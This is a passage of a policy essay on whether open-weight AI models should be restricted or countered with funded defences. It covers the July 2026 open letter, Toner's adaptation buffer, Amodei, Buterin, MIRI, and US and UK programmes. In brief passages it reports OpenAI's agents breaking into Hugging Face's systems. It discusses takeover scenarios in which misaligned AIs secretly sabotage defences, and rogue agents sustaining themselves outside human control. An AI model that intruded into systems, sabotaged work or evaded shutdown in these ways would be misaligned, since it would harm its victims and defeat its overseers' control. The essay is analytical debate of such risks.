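The largest statement by open-source advocates in 2026 was the open letter of 24 July. A week earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best American ones, and officials in Washington had begun to talk about a crackdown. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that the letter appeals to American competitiveness without mentioning China or Moonshot. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the letter was clearly an attempt to prevent a ban or other limits.

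Twenty-five companies signed it at first, by Fortune's count (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), although both mostly sell access to closed models. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, had a simple reason to sign. Its president said in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) that Chinese competition might bring prices down.

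The signatories spend only a few sentences of their letter arguing that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', but an incident that month had illustrated the point well. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. Uren (2026) recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that this meant submitting real attack commands, and that the closed models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.AI, on its own machines. The company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone.

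The claim that defenders need capable models is well supported, but it doesn't follow that everyone should have them, since publishing a model also equips attackers who had nothing as good. Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected that conclusion in his reply. Uren opposes a ban on foreign open models, but expects someone to remove the safeguards from a future one and carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. GLM-5.2 helped to investigate that break-in, but only after the agents had spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems.

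Defenders with comparable models may also still be far from safe, because an attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. If a company has 100 serious flaws and repairs each with 99% probability, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of repairing them all. Layers of defence help, because one flaw need not expose the whole system. Repairing flaws is also often harder than finding them. Aspen Digital reports that by 22 May, Anthropic had told the maintainers of open-source projects about roughly 530 serious flaws after scanning their code with Mythos, and the maintainers had patched 75. Several asked the company to slow down because they couldn't design fixes fast enough, so another model that finds flaws would not have helped them much.

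### Access to models, or programmes that use them

Microsoft and the other signatories called for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. They also asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to keep any action against companies copying closed models narrowly targeted. They did not ask for a budget for defence, which was also missing from the open-source submissions of 2025. The signatories include the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, so a lack of expertise in what defence costs can't explain the omission.

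For these advocates, "defence" mainly means that defenders have access to good models. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, similarly worries that strict rules and guardrails will stop start-ups and independent researchers from inventing things for defenders. This kind of access requires no public programme, only that the government not interfere with developers.

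Three days after the letter, a partly overlapping group, NVIDIA and its partners, went further. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities" and asks companies and governments to invest in shared infrastructure for defence, such as attack simulators and tools for testing systems. The request to governments doesn't specify an amount. Members are contributing some of their own work. IBM and Red Hat, for instance, have a project that supplies digitally signed patches for open-source software.

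Narayanan and Kapoor want public programmes to provide AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses that can't do it themselves, and to reward experts who report flaws in more than technology companies' products. In biology, they want better screening of orders and trusted experts who test the controls by trying to defeat them. Aspen Digital also wants policy to move beyond model restrictions. It proposes that CISA publish a catalogue of useful open and closed models, with worked examples and training, because an inexperienced security team can't tell which of a model's thousands of warnings matter.

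Open-source advocates who favour "defence instead of restriction" may want access to models or funding for defensive programmes. Those who want access have it once a proposed ban fails, but those who want programmes still need an appropriation. A supporter of restrictions looking for allies should therefore ask which programme they would fund.

### If the money never arrives

Narayanan and Kapoor compare a world that relies on defence with one that relies on limits, but politics could easily produce a world with neither. Blocking a restriction takes a few months of lobbying, often by companies that profit from the result, while building defences takes years of budgets and the beneficiaries are scattered. If open-source advocates block restrictions and nobody builds the defences, capable models will spread to attackers while their targets remain no better protected.

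Open-source advocates could fairly reply that limits on release work no better when defence is unfunded. If a capability will spread in six months anyway, a ban only postpones the same harm, and the delay is partly wasted if nobody uses it to patch vulnerabilities. But the delay still benefits the people who would have been attacked during those six months. Advocates who make this reply also no longer promise that society will be safe by other means. They argue only that limits work poorly.

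The order in which defences arrive and limits are lifted therefore matters. An advocate who sees defence as a real alternative to limits could agree to lift particular limits as particular defences come into service, much as Tse and colleagues tie release to resilience. The July signatories did not propose this. They objected to "premature" restrictions but did not say which defences would have to be missing for a restriction to be timely.

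### If attack is much easier than defence

Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about computer security because defenders have caught up before. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been better than people at finding many kinds of flaw. Defenders adopted the tools and had the advantage of knowing their own systems. During the transition, though, 15-year-olds could knock large shopping sites and search engines offline, and Narayanan and Kapoor think government help might have reduced the damage.

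*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, contains a gloomier forecast, in which defenders don't keep pace because attackers have stronger incentives and face fewer barriers to automation. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* gives a reason to take this forecast seriously. Its central thesis is that organisations adopt AI slowly, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as they are in hospitals and power companies. They acknowledge that an attacker can skip this slow process, but a hospital that wants to defend itself with AI can't.

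If the pessimists are right about some field, the case for defence *instead of* limits fails there, even if every criticism of limits is correct. Defenders could not stop attacks at later steps, and comparable models would not give each side a comparable chance. Capabilities would still spread, a single barrier would still be fragile, and limits would still burden innocent people. But that burden would be a weaker objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor demand the strongest justification for a restriction when a less restrictive alternative is available, and defence would no longer be a workable one.

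Even if defence failed, limits on release would work only if they covered more than one country. Lambert, who opposes restrictions, thinks only a global agreement could cap open models.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises a more fundamental objection. It forecasts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that estimates based on earlier technologies no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that forecast. If it proved right, their advice to spread powerful AI widely would be the first part of their programme to abandon, but early warning and better-protected hospitals would still be worth funding.

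## Why do others want defence alongside limits on AI?

Many people who worry about misuse want both limits and defences, because defences take time to build and limits eventually fail. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) found experts on AI and biology converging on a mixture of the two. The only limit on AI would be companies controlling access to capable models. For defence, DNA suppliers would screen orders, officials would monitor for incidents, and governments would prepare for the attacks that got through anyway.

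In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make a similar argument aimed at supporters of open models. They point out that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with the safeguards deliberately removed, and that one serious misuse could turn the public against openness altogether. Anyone who wants open release to survive therefore has a reason to want better-defended infrastructure. Their longer report, *Beyond the Binary* (2025), proposes tiered release, in which developers would publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that society can manage the risks.

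People who want both still disagree about how long the limits should last, and that affects how much defence and limits help each other.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues for short-term limits. Training the world's best model costs more every year, but reaching any given level of capability gets cheaper, as Bernardi and colleagues also stressed. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

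A government can therefore aim a rule at either the frontier or a fixed capability. The frontier is whichever models are the most capable at the time. Training them may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so officials have only a few organisations to watch. A fixed capability is a particular skill, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage, and every year more people can afford a model that has it. Toner compares enforcing this second kind of rule to policing nuclear weapons if bomb-makers needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

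Export controls can reduce the number of organisations able to train a leading model, but they can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. Keeping weapons from terrorists, by contrast, means controlling a fixed capability, so Toner expects any attempt to do so permanently to become invasive and ineffective.

Her alternative is for governments and industry to prepare during the time before a dangerous capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee the capability, perhaps because a company's tests show that its newest model almost has it. For a while, only a few companies own models with the capability. The buffer ends when cheap or downloadable models have it too.

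In computer security, officials could teach infrastructure operators what kinds of attack to expect and help them rework their systems. Security firms could build the best models into widely used defensive software before attackers have anything equivalent. In biology, governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and pay for antivirals that work against many viruses. Toner offers these ideas only as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

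One way to lengthen the buffer is to delay wide access to the capability, and Toner supports limited restrictions to do this. She values the current pattern, in which companies keep new frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. The other way is to detect the danger sooner, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. She thought the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving them meaningful help.

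Defenders need a buffer even if they always have better models than the attackers. Someone still has to install those models in places such as water companies, and many useful defences, such as masks, involve no AI. Toner thinks the alternative, relying on defenders having better models, works to some extent in some cases.

She doesn't promise her strategy will succeed. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In that case the buffer would disappear without warning, and no rule on new releases would help.

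Toner also says that her argument does not cover loss of control, where AI systems escape human authority. People have long experience of new tools falling into the wrong hands, but none of machines more capable than themselves, and she is "much less sanguine" about adapting to those. She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation worry about AI takeover at least as much as about terrorists, but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. Their listeners then think they are demanding permanent surveillance, when they may want only a year or two of delay. If she is right, some of the hostility between the two camps arises because supporters of restrictions don't say what they fear.

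### Keeping dangerous capabilities scarce for longer

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues for stronger and longer-lasting controls. It recommends sharing a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses widely if it favours defenders. If the technology favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe, the paper says governments should limit its spread. If it favours attackers but the harm would stay local, the paper describes the right policy as debatable.

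Hendrycks and colleagues would limit AI that could help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. A virus keeps copying itself while scientists look for a cure. Chrome gets frequent updates, but power station software may go unpatched for years because the station can't stop running or the developer has gone out of business. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, in which the United States spent heavily on intercepting nuclear missiles but never achieved a reliable shield.

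Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips rather like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences naming the buyer, and the chips could report their location and shut down if smuggled. AI companies would protect their models' weights against terrorists and insiders, but probably not against a rival superpower, because Hendrycks and colleagues think that level of security is implausible. Countries would also agree never to release the weights of a model as skilled as an expert virologist.

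Toner reads the nonproliferation proposals from Hendrycks and colleagues as an attempt to prevent access indefinitely. Much of what they propose looks permanent, since their ban on open-weight models with expert virology skills has no end date. But they also write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and gives policymakers time to protect infrastructure and stockpile equipment. Both sides therefore agree that controls buy time for defence, but disagree about how much. Measured lags between closed and open models are months rather than decades, which supports Toner's view.

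Controls aimed at terrorists don't restrain rival governments, so Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between states, with each threatening to sabotage the other's most destabilising AI projects. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, proposes that states combine limits with defence, through mutual restraint and resilience, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

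### Does delay make defence more valuable?

Two small examples help to explain why sensible people give opposite answers to this question. Both are illustrations, and all the numbers are invented.

Suppose attackers have a 0.4 chance of getting a capable model, with which they would do damage of 100. The expected damage is 40, and a restriction that cuts the chance to 0.2 reduces it by 20. If defenders have already halved the damage an attack would do, to 50, the same restriction reduces expected damage by only 10, from 20 to 10. Defence has made the restriction less valuable, so the two are substitutes.

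A government should still buy both measures if each costs 8, because even the second saves 10. If each costs 12, it should buy only one.

The second example adds time. Count months from the moment when people first foresee a danger. Let B be the month when the capability spreads and T the month when the defence is ready. B is then the length of Toner's adaptation buffer, and the exposure window is

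W = max(0, T − B)

If the defence is ready before the capability spreads, the window is zero. Otherwise, suppose attackers cause catastrophes at an average rate of 0.05 a month while it is open. The chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−0.05W)

where exp(−0.05W) is the chance of getting through the whole window unharmed. Suppose a restriction delays the spread by six months, from month 6 to month 12, and consider a period of 60 months.

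| | Spread at month 6 | Spread at month 12 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence in 60 months | 93% | 91% | 2 points |
| Defence ready at month 18 | 45% | 26% | 19 points |

Without a defence, the delay shortens the window from 54 months to 48, and a catastrophe is almost certain either way. With a defence on its way, the delay halves the window from 12 months to 6. Defence therefore makes the restriction much more valuable, so the two are complements. This is the arithmetic behind Toner's view that a short delay is worth having if people use the time.

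The calculation assumes that all attackers get the capability at once, that they attack at a steady rate, and that the defence works perfectly from the day it is ready. The last assumption is generous. If the defence only halves the rate of catastrophes from month 18 onwards, the delay cuts the chance of a catastrophe from about 81% to 74%, which is a smaller benefit than with a perfect defence but a larger one than with no defence.

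How long the restriction lasts matters more. If it lasts long enough, it can be sufficient by itself, and defence then makes it less necessary. In this example, the result reverses if the restriction can hold the capability back until about month 47 or later. Someone who expects a halt to last decades can therefore reasonably treat defence as a substitute for restriction, while someone who expects a leak within a year should treat it as a complement.

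The result also reverses if the defence is ready before the capability spreads, or within about two weeks afterwards, because a delay can then prevent almost nothing. And it depends on counting only whether at least one catastrophe happens. If every catastrophe matters equally, a six-month delay prevents 0.3 of them on average in both rows of the table, so defence does not change the delay's value. Defence and delay complement each other most when the first catastrophe matters most, as it would if it killed a large part of humanity.

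Finally, the restriction must not slow the defence. The Stimson Center worries that controls on models may divert money from patching, which would slow it. If the six-month delay also pushed the defence back by nine months, the chance of a catastrophe would rise from 45% to 53%. Gated access, in which a company gives a new model to security teams first, could speed up the defence, which is one reason to combine it with delay.

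*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* describes a dangerous period that begins when AI can speed up biological research and ends when a far more capable AI can reliably prevent the worst pandemics. If the defence depends on better AI, slowing all AI progress delays the defence too. In the essay's example, halving the speed of progress moves the start of the period from month 6 to month 12 and the end from month 18 to month 36. The period doubles from 12 months to 24, and the chance of a catastrophe rises from 45% to 70%. The essay still argues against speeding AI up, partly because a short period leaves little time to make the more capable AI safe. Slowing AI would not delay defences such as masks and air filters, which don't depend on better AI.

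### Amodei's case for testing first

Dario Amodei replied to the July open letter on 27 July 2026. His company, Anthropic, was the most prominent holdout from the campaign behind the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, and he thinks one would fail. He said that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would protect firms like his from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

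He asked for three other measures. The first is to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and crack down on smuggling. The second is to deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The third is mandatory testing before release. He welcomed proposals that would exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities. Testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree to some cooperation because biological weapons made with AI would threaten it too.

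He cites biology as a counterexample to the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders. He expects defence against a weaponised virus to take years, even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the production of Covid vaccines. He would rather settle such questions by testing before release than assume an answer.

This is a moderate position, and it allows an open-weight developer to win the argument by passing a test. Laboratory tests can measure how much a model helps a novice to make a virus or find a flaw in a program, but they can't show on their own whether defenders benefit more, because that also depends on factors outside the model, such as how quickly a hospital installs the patch. In his reply, Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails, and he doesn't ask for money for defence.

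Delay alone helps less when defence is slow to arrive. In the example above, if the defence takes 36 months instead of 18, the six-month delay cuts the chance of a catastrophe from about 78% to 70%, a reduction of 8 points instead of 19. Politics can add months too. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares governments facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. A supporter of restrictions who agrees with him about biology should therefore be especially keen to fund anything that speeds up the defence.

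### A decentraliser's emergency brake

Vitalik Buterin supports some restrictions on AI even though he distrusts central authority. When AI safety researchers told him that d/acc would arrive too late, he asked himself which rules he would accept if powerful AI were perhaps five years away. He first objected to existing proposals because rules based on the cost of training go out of date quickly and governments tend to exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster.

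His first choice is liability. He would hold users liable first, since they decide what the AI does, and then add the companies that offer it as a service and those that develop it, because an individual user may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. This would push developers towards tools that do what their users want. He also thinks that liability encourages companies to adopt defences, so this restriction would directly increase defence.

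If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip inside industrial AI hardware, which would run only if it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them independent of the military. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could keep one country's data centres running while switching off another's, and the armed forces would find it hard to get an exemption. The limits would not affect consumer laptops.

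Such a pause would be short, but Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. He calls both measures "temporary stopgaps" because laptops will probably match today's supercomputers in about five years. Lasting protection has to come from d/acc, which the pause would give people time to build.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) describes a treaty on the most advanced hardware as probably the least intrusive way to slow risky AI. Much of the security technology in such hardware would also help to protect ordinary computers, so public money for verifiable chips could serve both purposes. It is one of the few budget items that supporters of AI restrictions and supporters of decentralisation might both want, for different reasons.

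In Toner's terms, Buterin's brake targets the frontier rather than small models. An open-source developer could accept it more easily than a ban on publishing a particular skill, although cutting computing power by 90% or more would also hurt open developers while it lasted.

### Defence against AI that nobody controls

Many supporters of AI restrictions are more afraid of an AI system with aims of its own than of a human attacker, and they doubt that defensive technology would stop such a system.

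Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, explain why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, is pessimistic about defensive acceleration. It would have to work in every relevant domain. Governments can't deter a suicide terrorist by threatening to retaliate, so society would have to block each weapon that AI made available. Biological weapons look much easier to build than to stop. Defenders would also have to keep up as AI produced new weapons, and Barnett and Scher think relying on that would be reckless.

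They accept that defence may avoid some risks, and say that monitoring DNA synthesis, for example, could help at small cost. But they consider a worldwide halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction. They first want an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop frontier AI development everywhere if governments decide to. The treaty that Scher and colleagues later drafted would keep today's safe uses of AI available during a halt.

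The Off Switch and Buterin's signed chips both require governments to build the means for a halt before they agree that one is needed. Buterin plans for a halt of a year or two, spent on hurried defensive work, while MIRI's researchers think it might have to last decades.

Buterin is more hopeful about defence even against a superintelligence. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that in this scenario the attacking AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve.

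He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, that telling people at once when they are infected could cut it threefold, and that modest improvements to the immune system could cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. In computing, developers would use AI to find flaws in their code before releasing it. People would also have their own AI, running on their own devices and working in their interest, to help them resist a superhumanly persuasive AI. These defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already had a comfortable position might be deterred from attacking by a high chance of even partial failure.

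Defence can work only if no single AI gets far ahead of all the others. Buterin therefore wants to slow superintelligence and spread AI widely enough that defenders keep up. He considers hostility to open models dangerous in itself, though he doesn't want anyone to speed up frontier AI development merely because the result would be open.

Kokotajlo, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), replied that nobody in the bad ending knows how to make an AI loyal, so there are no loyal assistants to hand out. If the most capable AIs are all misaligned, they will also design the vaccines and check the code, and they can secretly do the important parts badly. The researcher Abram Demski made the same point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's leading figures, asked why, if defence naturally keeps pace, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

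Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, was less pessimistic. He suggested that a company could ask its AI and human experts to each list the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that the company's staff would agree on what counted as suspicious, especially if its leaders already trusted the AI. Davidson also thought that a six-month lead might not be decisive, because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover.

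The sabotage argument is strong against defences that a superintelligent AI would have to invent or operate, but much weaker against those that people install earlier and can check themselves, such as air filters, offline backups and manual controls in a power station. A public funder who takes loss of control seriously should prefer these and buy them early. Even then, they might only slow a superintelligence down. Kokotajlo adds that some dangers are too hard to defend against directly. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour, and he thinks superintelligence is similar, so the most powerful AIs themselves have to be safe.

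Less capable rogue systems are a more immediate problem, and ordinary security helps against them. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July 2026 by breaking into computers, as human intruders do. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible, and public money could pay for that kind of investigation. MIRI expects that rogue agents will soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control, which may make them harder to switch off.

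Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that longer timelines leave more room for defence and that hostility to open models is becoming riskier. A year after their exchange, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also require more openness from AI laboratories and spread power across more companies and countries.

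Effective defences against AI takeover would change the dispute over open models. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that a society able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would be protected whether the AI was misaligned or obeying a criminal, so even open-source AI would no longer threaten human survival. Nobody has built such defences yet. Better DNA screening and safer power stations can win restrictionists' support for a defence budget, but they give people who mainly fear takeover little reason to stop demanding limits on frontier AI.

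## Which governments backed both open models and defence in 2024 and 2025?

Governments can support open models and pay for defence before supporters of AI restrictions and open-source advocates agree. The United States, Britain, Germany and the European Union all did some of both in 2024 and 2025. Anyone hoping to strike a bargain between the two camps needs to know whether officials connected the two policies. Officials might accept open release because the defences are good enough, or try defences first and keep restrictions in reserve. If separate offices run the two policies, either one can lose its budget without anybody reconsidering the other.

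### Washington in 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to study models with downloadable weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the study, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024, drawing on 332 public comments. NTIA found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting open models, but also too little evidence to rule out a future need for restrictions.

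NTIA wanted officials to monitor the risks instead. For each risk, they would choose warning signs, set thresholds in advance and consider acting if a sign crossed its threshold. They would also track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model gaining it too. Any restriction has to be in place before that time runs out. NTIA recognised that most research examines models that are already out, so the evidence for restricting a model may appear only when it is too late to do so.

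Crossing a threshold would not automatically lead to a restriction. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, NTIA often preferred measures downstream of the model, such as email filters, limits on dangerous materials or sturdier systems.

An appendix gives the example of someone using a model to build a weapon. Officials ask how much education the person would need and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it, and a specialist supplier sells the materials under light rules, such as keeping a record of purchases, the suggested response is to restrict either the models or the materials. If the supplier and the buyer both need licences already, the suggested response is to do nothing, because controlling the materials makes controlling the model unnecessary. But if an average adult could build the weapon even with licensed materials, the only option is to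 restrict the models.

NTIA offered this as an illustration of how officials might decide, not as a policy. In it, officials would treat defence as a possible substitute for limits on release, and would impose limits where defence was not enough.

NTIA was much less clear about money. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and that building this capacity would probably take significant investment. It also listed extra spending on cyber defence among the possible costs of leaving models open. Taxpayers might therefore have to cover part of the cost of openness, but NTIA gave no estimate and had no budget to offer.

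Biden's order also led to a defence against biological threats, the synthesis screening framework for federally funded laboratories. *Public Comment Response to RFI*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, dates the framework to April 2024. By the end of Biden's term, about 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which cites The Washington Post. So the same administration tolerated open models and strengthened biodefence. But NTIA gave its advice because the evidence of added risk was weak, and the advice would have been the same even if no DNA supplier had screened orders.

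President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. This removed the policy behind NTIA's system of warning signs and thresholds before anyone had built the system. Some of the testing still went ahead. For instance, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's open models in September 2025.

### One plan, three pillars

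The Trump administration included both open models and defence in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025 after the consultation in which few organisations had asked for defence money. The plan has three pillars, and it covers open models under innovation, the security of critical infrastructure under infrastructure, and biosecurity under international diplomacy and security.

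In its AI action plan, the White House supported open models for reasons unrelated to defence. It cited their benefits for start-ups, academics and organisations with sensitive data. It also wanted the leading open models to be American because they might become global standards. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted in *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America's Path to Global AI Leadership* that the plan does not address the risks of relying on open models.

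The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". To encourage open release, the White House wanted to make it easier to rent large amounts of computing power for short periods, and to keep building the National AI Research Resource. It also told NTIA, which in 2024 had proposed monitoring open models for danger, to bring people together to promote them among small and medium-sized businesses.

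These two jobs are compatible, and the Trump administration had not ruled out restrictions. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers observes that the administration's plan arguably leaves room for NTIA's view that restrictions might become appropriate later. The plan also assigns CAISI to test whether leading American models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, since adversaries will probably have similar capabilities soon. NTIA had wanted to test closed models for much the same reason, as a preview of what open models would be able to do. But the White House set no threshold for test results that would trigger limits on release or more money for defence.

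The defensive passages vary a lot in how much they demand.

- **Biosecurity.** Every institution with federal research funding would have to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce the rule instead of accepting suppliers' word, and suppliers would share data about suspicious customers.
- **Critical infrastructure.** The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where operators could share information about AI-related threats, and would publish guidance on responding to them. CISA, the cyber defence agency, would add AI to its instructions for handling incidents.
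- **Synthetic media.** The standards agency NIST would consider turning a programme that evaluates deepfake detectors into a formal guideline. The Justice Department would advise on how courts and tribunals should treat possibly fake evidence.

The biosecurity passage is the strongest because it creates a duty and calls for enforcement. The synthetic media passage consists mostly of requests for officials to consider, explore or comment, and they could meet all of these requests without protecting anyone outside a courtroom.

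A plan of this kind can't appropriate money. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* welcomed the screening rule, which had been one of the Johns Hopkins group's main requests, but expected that a database for catching people who split a dangerous order among several suppliers would need funding from Congress. Congress had not fully funded the research resource either. On infrastructure, the White House acknowledged that many operators have little money, but offered them information and guidance rather than funding. Learning about more weaknesses does little for a small water company that can't afford to fix the ones it already knows about.

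In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million and NVIDIA committed $77 million for the research institute Ai2 to build fully open models for scientists.

### What the United States had delivered by December 2026

The administration was slow to act on even its strongest defensive promise, the screening rule. An executive order of May 2025 had already called for a revised policy by August 2025. A year after that deadline, the administration had not issued one and had cast doubt on the old policy. It had also cut the White House biosecurity team, which at times left nobody there working solely on biosecurity, according to The Jerusalem Post. It closed the White House pandemic office too, and reopened it in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

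The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and phases in over 340 days, until October 2027. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, reports that the government made NIST responsible for enforcement without giving it enough money. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether the funding would come. Universities were still preparing in November because the first purchasing deadlines lay ahead, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explained.

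The rule covers only federally funded research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend it and that the legal text for doing so already exists. This gap matters for a trade with open-source advocates because someone who downloads an open model to misuse it is unlikely to have federal funding.

Still, the screening policy outlived a change of president, which counts in its favour. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum behind screening to a rare combination of bipartisan support on national security grounds, an industry that wants the requirements written into law, and a series of biosecurity incidents. Hopkins does not include supporters of AI restrictions or open-source advocates among the causes.

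In July 2026, the White House announced a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group would do much of the work that the plan had assigned to the new information centre, though officials may not regard the two as the same thing.

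Other parts of the government's cyber defence looked weaker. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that CISA was missing from public discussion of the task force meant to protect Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. Experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The task force met on 12 November to discuss how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. But EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) pointed out that the 2015 law encouraging companies to share information about cyber threats was by then close to expiring.

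Meanwhile the administration moved towards screening AI models themselves, under a framework that had still not been published in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported this. The administration did not follow the process NTIA had set out, which included public thresholds and a comparison of limits with other defences. So the United States did not put into practice the idea of trying defence before restriction, though it had worked the idea out more carefully than any other country.

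### British grants for a resilient society

Britain's programme was smaller but had a budget. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, ministers promised up to £8.5 million for research into what they called systemic AI safety. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* describes the aim as understanding how society can adapt to AI, which is close to what Bernardi and colleagues mean by adaptation.

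The first phase of the UK's systemic AI safety grants opened on 15 October 2024, offering £4 million in grants of up to £200,000. The AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the AI Security Institute, ran the scheme with two public research funders. techUK's *UK Launches £200,000 Grants for Systemic AI Safety* (2024) lists deepfakes, misinformation, AI-driven cyberattacks and the failure of AI systems in critical sectors among the research subjects. In 2025 the institute opened a separate £5 million Challenge Fund, again with grants of up to £200,000, for research on AI security and safety, including how to keep critical systems from failing.

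A grant of £200,000 might employ a couple of researchers for about a year. They could study why hospital staff fall for cloned voices, or how a failure in one AI system would spread through a power network, but the scheme did not provide for anyone to retrain the staff or rebuild the network. Paying for research first makes sense when most defences are untested, but the research will not make Britain safer until a health service or power company has a budget to act on the results.

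UK ministers wanted defensive technologies so that people would accept AI, whether open or closed. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* presents the grants as a way to boost public trust while businesses adopt AI. When the government launched the Challenge Fund, it also argued that tackling risks would remove barriers to adoption. Supporters of AI restrictions and open-source advocates could both accept that reasoning, but it gives neither side any assurance about whether models will be released openly.

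Britain passed no law on releasing model weights in 2024 or 2025, and its support for openness was mostly practical. In May 2024 its AI Safety Institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, for anyone to use and modify. In July 2025 the government announced a fellowship for engineers to build open-source AI tools inside government. Meta, which has an interest in open models, paid for the fellowship with $1 million, while public money went to defence research.

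### Brussels writes a rule, Berlin pays maintainers

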